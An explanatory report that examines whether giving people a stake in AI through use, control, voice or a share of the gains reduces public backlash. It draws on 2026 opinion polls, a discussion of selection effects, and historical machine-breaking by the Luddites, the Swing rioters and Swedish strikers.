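# Public attitudes to AI and participation: does giving people a stake reduce backlash?

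## What would it mean to give people a stake in AI, and how do they see it now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, translating, diagnosing illness and programming. Its use spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Yet more of them expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (40%) than expected it to be good (16%).

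Opposition to AI now ranges from grumbling to marches, lawsuits and campaigns against data centres. Many of those who try to explain it say that ordinary people object because they are watching a change that others make. If they are right, giving people a part in AI would reduce their opposition.

### The claim and the people who make it

In its strongest form, the claim is that having a stake in an AI system causes a person to object to it less than they otherwise would. People who use a tool learn from experience what it is good for and where it fails, so they no longer depend on the news for an opinion. If they can overrule it, they can stop it from doing damage in their own work. People whom managers listened to before deciding have a reason to accept a decision they dislike, and those who earn more when the technology succeeds have something to offset their losses. Without any of these,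 people face a risk that strangers chose and benefit from. Hostility would be a sensible response, and it wouldn't take ignorance or technophobia to explain it.

Politicians, academics and campaigners have made versions of this argument. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, lost a primary for Congress in 2026 after a group with AI industry money spent more than $7.6 million against him. That September he started a nonprofit called Who Decides. The headline of Gioino (2026), *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, comes from Bores's summary of what he wants. In Britain, Devlin (2026) wrote in *Down with AI doom* that "people are getting increasingly frustrated at having no say" in how the technology develops. Devlin leads an institute at King's College London that had just studied the British pushback. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026),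 from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), blames a double crisis of legitimacy, in which people have no real influence over decisions that affect them and power over the technology is becoming concentrated in a few hands.

*Position* (2025), an academic paper that argues for a "right to AI", proposes local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data infrastructure. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) sees a "yawning gap" between AI elites and everyone else, and wants experts' tests of AI systems to take account of the public's experience with them.

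Others propose giving the public a financial stake instead of a vote. The British think tank IPPR (2026) warned ministers of a "techlash" unless the public shares in the gains from AI, and proposed a sovereign AI fund to share them. Interest in ownership crosses party lines. ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition* lists Gavin Newsom, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman and Donald Trump among the people who have reportedly looked at some version of the idea.

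These arguments mix a claim about what people deserve with a prediction about opposition. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies deserve a voice in how those institutions use AI. That can be true even if having a voice changes nobody's mind. For example, a town may deserve a vote on a data centre and use it to vote no. IPPR's warning, by contrast, is a prediction about opposition that could prove wrong.

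### Use, control, voice and a share of the gains

People who call for participation often mean different things by it. A stake, meaning any real part a person has in a change, can take four forms. A nurse whose hospital is bringing in an AI system to write up patients' notes can serve as an example.

- *Use* is working with an AI system, or receiving its services, oneself. The nurse dictates and the system writes the note.
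- *Control* is the power to adjust or overrule a tool in one's own task. The nurse can correct the note, or switch the system off and type.
- *Voice* is a chance to speak to a decision before somebody makes it, with or without the power to change it. The hospital asks its nurses for their views before it signs the contract.
- *A share of the gains* is money, property or another benefit that rises with the success of the technology. The hospital pays the nurses a bonus out of what the system saves.

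Any of these can exist without the others. An employer can order staff to use a tool they cannot adjust, and a national fund could send dividends to people who have never opened a chatbot. A hospital clerk who has none of the four, and who will lose their job to the savings, is a spectator. Bores offers voice and IPPR offers a share, so a trial that gave office workers free chatbots would provide little evidence about either proposal.

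Backlash covers any organised or expressed opposition, and some forms take more effort or sacrifice than others. Telling a pollster that AI is bad for society takes no real effort. Boycotting a company by cancelling a subscription means giving up a little convenience, and a march takes up a Saturday, as it did for the protesters in central London on November 21, 2026 whose photograph accompanies Daly's article. Residents can vote against a data centre in a local ballot, screenwriters can strike until a studio limits its use of AI, and a warehouse worker can sabotage a sorting robot by taping over its camera.

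Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that what people think about something, how they feel about it and what they do about it are separate matters. The vast majority of survey questions on AI cover only what people think. Answers to different survey questions can also diverge. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of an American survey, in spring and summer 2026. Between them, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Giving people a stake in AI might reduce one kind of opposition without changing another.

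### Why a gap between participants and spectators proves little

The obvious test is to compare people who have a stake with people who do not. In Annenberg's summer round, heavy users of AI split evenly on its impact on the country, while non-users were negative by 54% to 9%. Use may not explain this gap, because people who already like AI are more likely to take it up. This kind of prior difference between participants and others is called a selection effect, and it can produce a very large gap even if taking part changes no one's attitude.

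Suppose that 300 people out of 1,000 favour AI before they have access to it, and that nobody changes their mind afterwards. Of those 300, 80% start using it, compared with 20% of the other 700.

| | Take up AI | Do not take it up | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour AI beforehand | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Do not favour it | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
| Share favourable | 63% | 10% | 30% |

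Using AI has had no effect on people's attitudes to it. But a pollster who arrives at this point finds that 63% of users and 10% of non-users are favourable, and may well conclude that using AI wins people over.

Less extreme sorting also produces a gap between users and non-users. If 60% of supporters and 40% of the rest take up AI, 39% of users and 22% of non-users favour it. More generally, if a share *p* of people favour AI, and fractions *a* of the supporters and *b* of the rest take it up, the favourable share among users is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), which equals *p* only when *a* = *b*.

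Selection also affects the other kinds of stake, and it can run in the opposite direction. Angry residents are probably more likely than contented ones to attend a public meeting, so a survey of attendees would make it look as if having a say made people hostile. Adjusting for age, schooling or income only partly corrects for this, because participation depends on people's prior attitudes, which a one-off survey doesn't record.

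Researchers have ways round the problem, of which random assignment is the cleanest. If a lottery gives the AI system to 500 of the 1,000 people, each half contains about 150 supporters, and any later gap beyond what chance would produce is the system's doing. (Some winners will refuse the prize. The honest comparison is then between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, since looking only at the takers lets the sorting back in.)

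Before-and-after measurement means asking the same people twice. In the example, users would be 63% favourable both times, and the illusion would disappear. But opinions can also change between surveys for other reasons. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both of its rounds, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points in about four months. A researcher who had given out free chatbots that spring might have attributed the rise to them. Researchers therefore need to compare the change among participants with the change among similar people who did not take part. They also need to track individuals rather than categories such as "non-users". The share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the rounds, so the non-users in summer were partly different people from those in spring.

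In a natural experiment, people receive a stake through an accident or a rule, regardless of their opinion of AI. For example, a firm might install a tool in its northern offices a year before its southern ones because of an old contract. The design depends on the timing being unrelated to opinion, so if the northern managers had lobbied for the tool, selection would again bias the comparison.

### Opinion in 2026

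National polls rarely have any of these features when it comes to stakes. They measure the level of opinion and how it changes, and question wording affects both. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five used random samples; Roser excluded polls of volunteers who sign up online, which can be very inaccurate.

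Four of the five surveys are the Annenberg summer round and those behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fifth is an October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

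| Survey | Dates in 2026 and number of adults | What people had to judge | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
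| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13; 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in each of these polls, by margins ranging from nearly six to one to less than three to two. Much of that variation seems to come from the answer options. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an option. Quinnipiac found 16 points more for harm and 25 points more for good. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac also asked about daily life and polled by telephone. Still, people in the middle seem to lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose. Few people are very enthusiastic about AI. In the Ipsos poll, 2% said it was extremely good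 for society, while 17% said it was extremely bad.

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, with a slightly different introduction in the first year. The share of people who are "more concerned than excited" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. The share who are "more excited than concerned" has halved, from 18% to 9%. The recent change is among adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, though they are among the keenest users of chatbots.

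People also worry about the pace of AI development. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% called its pace "about right" and 8% called it "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In February, Gottfried and colleagues had found that 63% thought it was moving "too quickly".

People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In that February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better, compared with 40% and 16% for society. In October, according to ABC News, Americans split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them. This complicates the claim that giving people a stake reduces backlash, because a stake improves a person's own position and people are more worried about society.

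Not every poll shows negative opinion. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters in July 2026, in which 56% viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. A few months earlier, NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters and found that 26% viewed it favourably and 46% negatively, according to The Washington Times (2026). Favourable opinion can hardly have risen by 30 points in that time. More than a quarter of NBC's voters took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, so the answer options probably explain part of the difference, and differences between the samples may explain more.

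Attitudes to AI vary considerably outside the United States. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans or Britons. British attitudes are similar to American ones. The blog *Artificial Debates* cites a representative survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited.

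### Experts, the public and the wish for a say

People who work on AI are much more positive about it than the public. *Artificial Debates* describes a 2025 Pew study that surveyed both groups. In that study, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public, and 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

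Many experts have every kind of stake in AI. They use it, they can adjust it, policymakers consult them, and their incomes tend to rise with the field. The gap between experts and the public therefore fits the claim that having a stake reduces backlash, but it also clearly reflects selection, since few people who loathed AI will have spent years becoming experts in it. Both groups may also be right about how much AI will benefit them personally. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), says that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, based on the past 20 years of technology.

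The public says it wants a part in AI. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults for Pew in June 2025 and found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 57% thought they had little or none. The news story *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* highlighted both figures. But control can mean the power to refuse AI. Someone who wants to switch off the AI summaries above their search results wants less of the technology, and letting them do so might reduce their use of AI without improving their opinion of it.

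*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Bores's organisation sponsored the poll, and few voters seem likely to side with the billionaires. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so the wish for a say is broad but not pressing for most people. Wanting a say also doesn't show that getting one would change people's opinions, since many people value their vote and still dislike the government.

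### Rival explanations of negative opinion

Fear for jobs is the most familiar alternative explanation. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expected losses within ten years. Fear for one's own job is much rarer. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of adults foresaw fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites British figures from May 2023 that show a similar gap, with 64% expecting net job losses and 14% worried about their current job. If fear for jobs drives opinion, people seem to be worried mostly about other people's jobs, or perhaps their children's.

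A more political explanation is that opposition to AI is really opposition to elites. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a 2026 essay, traces it to about 1980. It argues that the rich in English-speaking countries have since kept the gains from globalisation and automation and left the costs to others, so people do not believe the benefits of AI will reach them this time. The essay draws on the writer Jasmine Sun, who describes an "AI populism" whose adherents see AI as a project of out-of-touch billionaires and do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful. It also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who doubts that AI is special and sees ordinary anger at an unequal economy. Kornbluh, who formerly ran the US National AI Office, likewise says in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that the issue is who holds power and to whom they answer.

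If Sun is right, the four kinds of stake should have very different effects. A better chatbot, or a setting to adjust it, would do little for someone who objects to the people behind it. Money or power over decisions might help. The essay calls for higher wages, shorter working weeks, taxes on exceptional AI profits and part-public ownership. *Artificial Debates* is more pessimistic and predicts that an ambitious politician will organise the resentment around a demand to ban AI. The size of the backlash would then depend on politicians as well as on public opinion.

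Distrust is widespread. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* describes a poll in which 55% agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. But distrust does not closely match people's overall opinion of AI. Gallup found trust in business somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, but about as many people thought AI did more harm than good (39% in 2026, 40% in 2023). In the October poll, 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society while 36% saw a high risk of more inequality, so at least one Republican in ten thinks AI is bad for society without seeing a high risk that it will increase inequality.

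The essay's other evidence is China, where people are optimistic about AI and, according to the essay, trust their rulers because living standards have risen. That may be right, but fast growth could also make people optimistic about technology whatever they think of their rulers, and respondents in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters.

Pace and lack of control are harder still to isolate. Saying AI is moving "too fast" may be more a way of expressing unease than a cause of it, since anyone who expects harm would want it to come later. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) puts control at the centre of public worry, but the pollster's own figures fit that only loosely. Voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, and their top concern was whether they could trust and rely on the models.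 "Control" in these polls can also mean either humanity's control over AI or the respondent's own. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which concerns only the first meaning.

People may also dislike AI because they expect it to do harm. Across its two rounds, Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life and subtracted the share of negative expectations from the share of positive ones. Privacy scored lowest at −63 points, followed by children's safety online at −50 and jobs at −46. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It is not obvious how a bonus or a hearing would ease that concern.

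Polls of this kind cannot show which explanation matters most, because majorities agree with nearly all of them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the AP, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and says he can do nothing to control it, which could count as fear for his job or as lack of control. Changes over time help a little. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who said businesses are not open enough about their use of AI stayed at about three in four. This suggests that worry about jobs shifted opinion more than distrust did that year, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two polls, and Gallup found that trust fell by four points over much the same period. To separate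 the explanations, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for example by guaranteeing people's jobs while the company keeps making the decisions, or by letting people make the decisions while their jobs stay at risk.

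## Why did people resist earlier machines?

Employers and governments have sometimes introduced machines among workers with very different legal rights, bargaining power and chances of finding other work. Though unplanned, these episodes come close to an experiment that no pollster could run on a whole country, testing how such differences affect resistance. The best-known episode is the Luddite movement, in which English textile workers smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816.

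### The Luddites

The original Luddites were selective about the technology they opposed, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology on principle. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes disputes in three regions where workers signed their threats with the name Ned Ludd. According to legend, Ludd was an apprentice who smashed his knitting frame with a hammer after being told to adjust it. All three regions were in a slump. War with Napoleon had closed export markets, and two poor harvests had made food expensive.

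The attacks began among the framework knitters of the East Midlands, who made stockings on hand-operated frames in villages around Nottingham. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent every week, whether or not they had work. By 1811 piece rates were falling, and some hosiers were using wide frames, on which a worker with little training could knit flat cloth to be cut and sewn into cheap stockings. The knitters regarded these "cut-ups" as a fraud on the buyer. They also thought them illegal, because a charter from Charles II allowed their trade to destroy frames that made deceitful goods.

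The knitters demanded the old rates and properly made stockings. Early in 1811, men in the village of Arnold broke into workshops where frames were making cut-ups, stockings sewn from pieces of knitted cloth. They removed the frames' jack-wires, which stopped the machines without lasting damage. The hosiers did not give way. On March 11, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed about 50 frames. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the peace seems to have held through the summer.

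It broke down in the autumn, as trade worsened and wide frames spread. In November, attackers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed the wide frames and the furniture, but left the standard frames alone. Some hosiers then agreed to raise pay, and the knitters published a list of the firms that had signed, which implied that the other firms were still targets. But many hosiers ignored the agreement. In one week that winter, knitters broke nearly a hundred frames.

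The government responded with a bill that made frame-breaking punishable by death. It became law in March 1812, although the town clerk of Nottingham had warned that informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. The knitters then turned to Parliament, collecting more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, thought the only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning believers in Adam Smith's free markets. There were enough of them in Parliament to strip the bill of most of its content, and in July the House of Lords rejected what was left.

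In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy hand shears. The shearing frame did the same job and would end their trade. The croppers had already lost in Parliament, which in 1809 repealed the old laws that restricted finishing machinery. From February 1812 they raided small workshops at night. One owner, James Brook, had taken his shearing frame apart in the hope of being spared, but the raiders smashed it and left his hand shears intact. By April most small workshops had given up the machines, but the large mills kept them. At Rawfolds, one of these mills, the owner and soldiers drove off attackers and fatally wounded two of them. Later that month gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

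In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms during food riots and radical agitation. On April 24 they burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms.

The authorities sent in troops, perhaps 35,000 counting local militia. They also used spies, night patrols and brutal interrogations. Mass hangings in January 1813 ended the main movement, though frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and 1816.

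### Bargaining or defending a right

Many of these workers did not object to machinery itself. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) distinguished attacks on new labour-saving machines from the much older practice of breaking machines to put pressure on employers, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so a strike would fail as soon as hungry neighbours accepted the work. Nobody could work on a broken frame, however, and the knitters usually did not own the frames. In the 1740s, coal miners in Northumberland won a sizeable pay rise after burning pithead machinery that they needed for their own work, so hostility to the machinery is an unlikely motive.

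Workers were selective about which machines they opposed. In Lancashire in 1778–80, rioters spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 but later fought typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade their work.

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), wanted to rescue the Luddites from "the enormous condescension of posterity". In a passage that Randall quotes, he argues that Luddism arose when the state was abolishing laws that had protected working people and imposing free-market economics on them against their will. On this reading, the knitters were enforcing their charter, and the croppers were defending rights that Parliament had taken away.

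The two readings imply different remedies. If the Luddites smashed frames to bargain, a better offer should have stopped them, as one apparently did in the summer of 1811. If they were defending a right, higher pay would have settled only part of the quarrel. Thompson's reading, that they were defending a right, better explains who joined in. Neither of the men who died at Rawfolds was a cropper, and those killed in an attack on a cotton mill at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. But all of them had their own grievance over food prices, so their presence doesn't prove that they were defending the weavers' rights.

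### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Historians have better data on a later wave of machine-breaking. From 1830 to 1832, farm workers in England rioted in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson or attacks on threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

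Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements. Most were for farms that had a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

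That gap could be misleading. For example, farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected who bought a machine but was unrelated to labourers' mood, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so farmers in parishes with heavy soil bought fewer machines. Compared with a parish with no heavy soil, one with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots, after adjusting for differences such as population density. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034).

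The figure of 6.4 riots per machine is probably much too high, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had ever been advertised in only 36 of them. If the newspapers recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference in machines between the two kinds of parish was nine times larger than the recorded one, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots, still more than double the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

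The method also fails if soil influenced riots in some other way. This seems less likely because parishes with heavy soil had similar poor relief, occupations and population density to other parishes, and similar levels of unrest before 1830. But the poor harvest of 1830 may have hurt wheat-growing parishes most.

Access to other jobs seems to have weakened the effect. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where labourers used to graze animals. Both results are simple correlations, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the data. They suggest that labourers who could leave were less likely to riot. However, a job in a Lancashire mill only let labourers live without threshing work and did not give them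 a stake in the threshing machine.

Machines alone were not enough to start a riot. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, notes that in many places people had worked alongside threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them collectively. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that someone will always throw a match, so researchers need to explain the conditions that let the fire spread.

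### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

A new technology can also strengthen workers. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) studied 2,470 Swedish parishes in the early twentieth century, when the state was building an electricity grid. The first main line connected two large hydroelectric plants, Olidan and Älvkarleby. The 192 sampled parishes along the route got electricity because of their location, and they did not have significantly more strikes than other parishes before the line existed.

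After parishes were connected to electricity, strikes there rose by about 11% relative to other parishes. Strikes for higher pay rose by almost 10%, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by 3%. The local labour force also grew by about 11%. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the dataset that may have been attempts to block new technology. Electrification had made workers harder to replace and stoppages more expensive, and workers used this leverage to seek higher pay.

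Having a stake in a new technology does not always bring harmony. Swedish industrial workers had something to gain from electricity and did not fight it, but they fought their employers more often over the proceeds. A study that counted every dispute as backlash would find that electrification had increased backlash.

The study is less informative about workers who stood to lose from the technology. Electric motors threatened farm labourers' jobs, but these labourers did not strike more. They may not have minded, or they may have been too weak to strike, since they had no lasting national union until 1918. The split between the two kinds of strike is also less certain than the overall rise. When Molinder and colleagues looked at agriculture and the rest of the economy separately, they could not statistically distinguish the effect on strikes for higher pay from the effect on defensive strikes.

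### Three theories and what they predict

The simplest theory is that people resist machines that make them poorer. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people who stand to lose from a technology, and cannot stop it in the market, try other means such as riots or laws. According to VoxEU's *electricity adoption technological change and social conflict*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey similarly argues that electrification and the other inventions of that period provoked little machine-breaking because they created plenty of good jobs that were fairly easy to learn.

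Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, saw resistance as a wider conflict over who gains and who decides. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), his history of disputes over technologies from coffee to genetically modified crops, argues that people fear losing their identity and way of life as well as their income. Opposition is strongest when the benefits seem likely to go to a few people and the risks to many.

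The social psychologist Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compared resistance to pain. Pain draws attention to a part of the body where something is wrong, and resistance can draw attention to a badly designed technology. If Bauer is right, reducing resistance without fixing the fault would be a mistake.

These theories often make the same prediction. All three would explain why a cropper resisted if he had lost his trade to a mill owner he had never chosen and thought the machine did worse work. Their predictions differ when people get one kind of stake but not another. Suppose that two offices install the same software and cut the same number of hours. In one, the managers consult the staff beforehand but change nothing. If only material loss matters, staff in the two offices should be equally hostile. Under Juma's theory, the consulted staff could be a little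 less hostile, provided they believe they had some influence. Bauer's theory predicts no improvement, because the software still has the same faults.

The table sets out these predictions, along with those of the popular view that people resist technology because they don't understand it.

| Explanation of resistance | What should reduce it | What should do little | A result that would count against it |
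| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material loss (Mokyr, Frey) | A share of the gains, or an equally good job elsewhere | Voice that leaves the outcome unchanged | People whose losses are fully covered remain just as hostile |
| Conflict over who gains and who decides (Juma) | Voice with real influence, and a fair share of the gains | Payments that others set and can withdraw | People with the same losses are equally hostile whether or not they had influence |
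| A warning of faults (Bauer) | Control, or voice that leads to a better design | Payments, or voice that changes nothing | Opposition stays the same after the faults are fixed |
| Ignorance | Use, or accurate information | Payments | People who know the technology well are just as hostile |

Changes in attitude after people use a tool are a particularly good test of why they resist it. If people resist out of ignorance, experience should make them friendlier. On Bauer's theory, experience with a bad tool should make them more hostile, because they discover its faults. If material loss is the cause, the effect of use should depend on whether the tool raises or threatens the user's earnings.

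### Did the machine-breakers misunderstand machines?

The claim that resistance comes from ignorance fits the Luddites poorly, because framework knitters worked on knitting machines every day. For years they did not object to wide frames that made pantaloons, but they attacked the frames when hosiers used them for cut-up stockings. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December 1811 that knitters were breaking frames because the goods were poor, not because the frames were new. Bauer's theory predicts this kind of specific complaint, although the knitters also had an interest in calling their competitors' stockings bad.

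Some educated people also sympathized with the machine-breakers. Hobsbawm reports that in 1830 some Wiltshire farmers left their threshing machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. So many magistrates were advising farmers to stop using the machines that Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property.

A better version of the claim is that the workers understood the machines but not the economy, but even workers who understood both could have reason to resist. The radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites in 1816 that employers would spend the wages they saved on other things, and so create work elsewhere. There was a lot of truth in this in the long run, but a middle-aged cropper could accept the argument and still expect to end his life poorer, because the new work might go to somebody younger in another town.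 Griffin notes that Cobbett himself had turned against threshing machines by 1831. Hobsbawm points out that David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of the time, thought workers had good reason to oppose machinery.

All these people knew the machines at first hand. Their example is weaker evidence about people who oppose a technology they have never touched.

### Did the lack of a political voice cause the violence?

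Historians disagree about how political the Luddites were. Thompson thought the movement was close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis saw little connection with radical politics and regarded machine-breaking as a deliberate industrial tactic. John Dinwiddy found that trade disputes and politics became entangled in the north, but not in the East Midlands. Randall thinks the mixture varied by time and place, which seems the safest reading because some of the evidence comes from paid spies.

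The argument that workers resisted machines because they lacked a voice rests on comparisons between regions and periods. In 1812 the knitters still hoped Parliament would help them, and their letters appealed to custom and law. The croppers had already lost in Parliament, and their letters were more menacing. Randall suggests that lobbying may have kept many knitters away from the radicals. During the West Country weavers' riots of 1726–7, the government encouraged both sides to submit a proper petition. According to Hobsbawm, Parliament then approved an agreement that gave the weavers very much what they wanted.

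But the weavers got better terms as well as a hearing, so we can't tell from their case which of the two mattered. The knitters got a hearing without better terms. While they were lobbying Parliament, two men shot and wounded a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's pay and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Frame-breaking had mostly stopped by then, but the troops and the new death penalty are at least as likely a reason as the petition.

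Unions may have mattered more than votes. Parliament had banned them in 1799, and workers who could not openly organise a strike had more reason to break machines, though Randall objects that the Luddites' trades were well organised anyway. In Sweden, organised strikes replaced riots in the second half of the nineteenth century, when most working men still could not vote in national elections. Later British unions often tried to secure work on the new machines for their members, on union terms, instead of breaking them.

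English farm labourers also gave up machine-breaking long before most of them got the vote in 1884, half a century after the Swing riots. Repression is one explanation, since the courts passed 252 death sentences after the riots. Another is that the labourers had partly won. Hobsbawm found that they soon lost the wage rises they had gained in 1830, but threshing machines did not come back on anything like the old scale.

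## Do people who use AI, or can adjust it, think better of it?

Regular users of AI have a much better opinion of it than people who avoid it, whereas framework knitters worked on knitting machines every day and still smashed some of them. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives, whether they trusted the information it gave, and whether it would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years.

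| Personal use of AI | Trust AI's information some or a lot | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 20% | 19% | 65% |

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. That may be right, but the pattern could also be fully explained by people who already trust AI being more likely to use it. Occasional users are almost three times as likely as never-users to trust information from AI, but nearly as likely to think AI will make society worse.

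Across age groups, however, higher use doesn't go with more favorable views of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of Americans under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share of those aged 50 and over. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

### Why opinion did not improve as use spread

National opinion of AI has not improved as more Americans have used it, though it should have if using AI made people approve of it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, before most people had tried a chatbot, and has barely changed since. More recently, SurveyMonkey's *AI Sentiment study* (2026) found that in a year the share of Americans using AI at least weekly rose from 26% to 33%, and the share who were concerned about it rose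 from 28% to 31%.

People who use AI can be more positive about it than non-users even while use spreads and opinion gets worse. Early users of a technology tend to be enthusiasts. People who start later, perhaps because their employer bought a licence, may have more doubts, so the average user becomes less enthusiastic even though nobody has changed their mind. News about layoffs or electricity bills can also make both users and non-users more negative without closing the gap between them.

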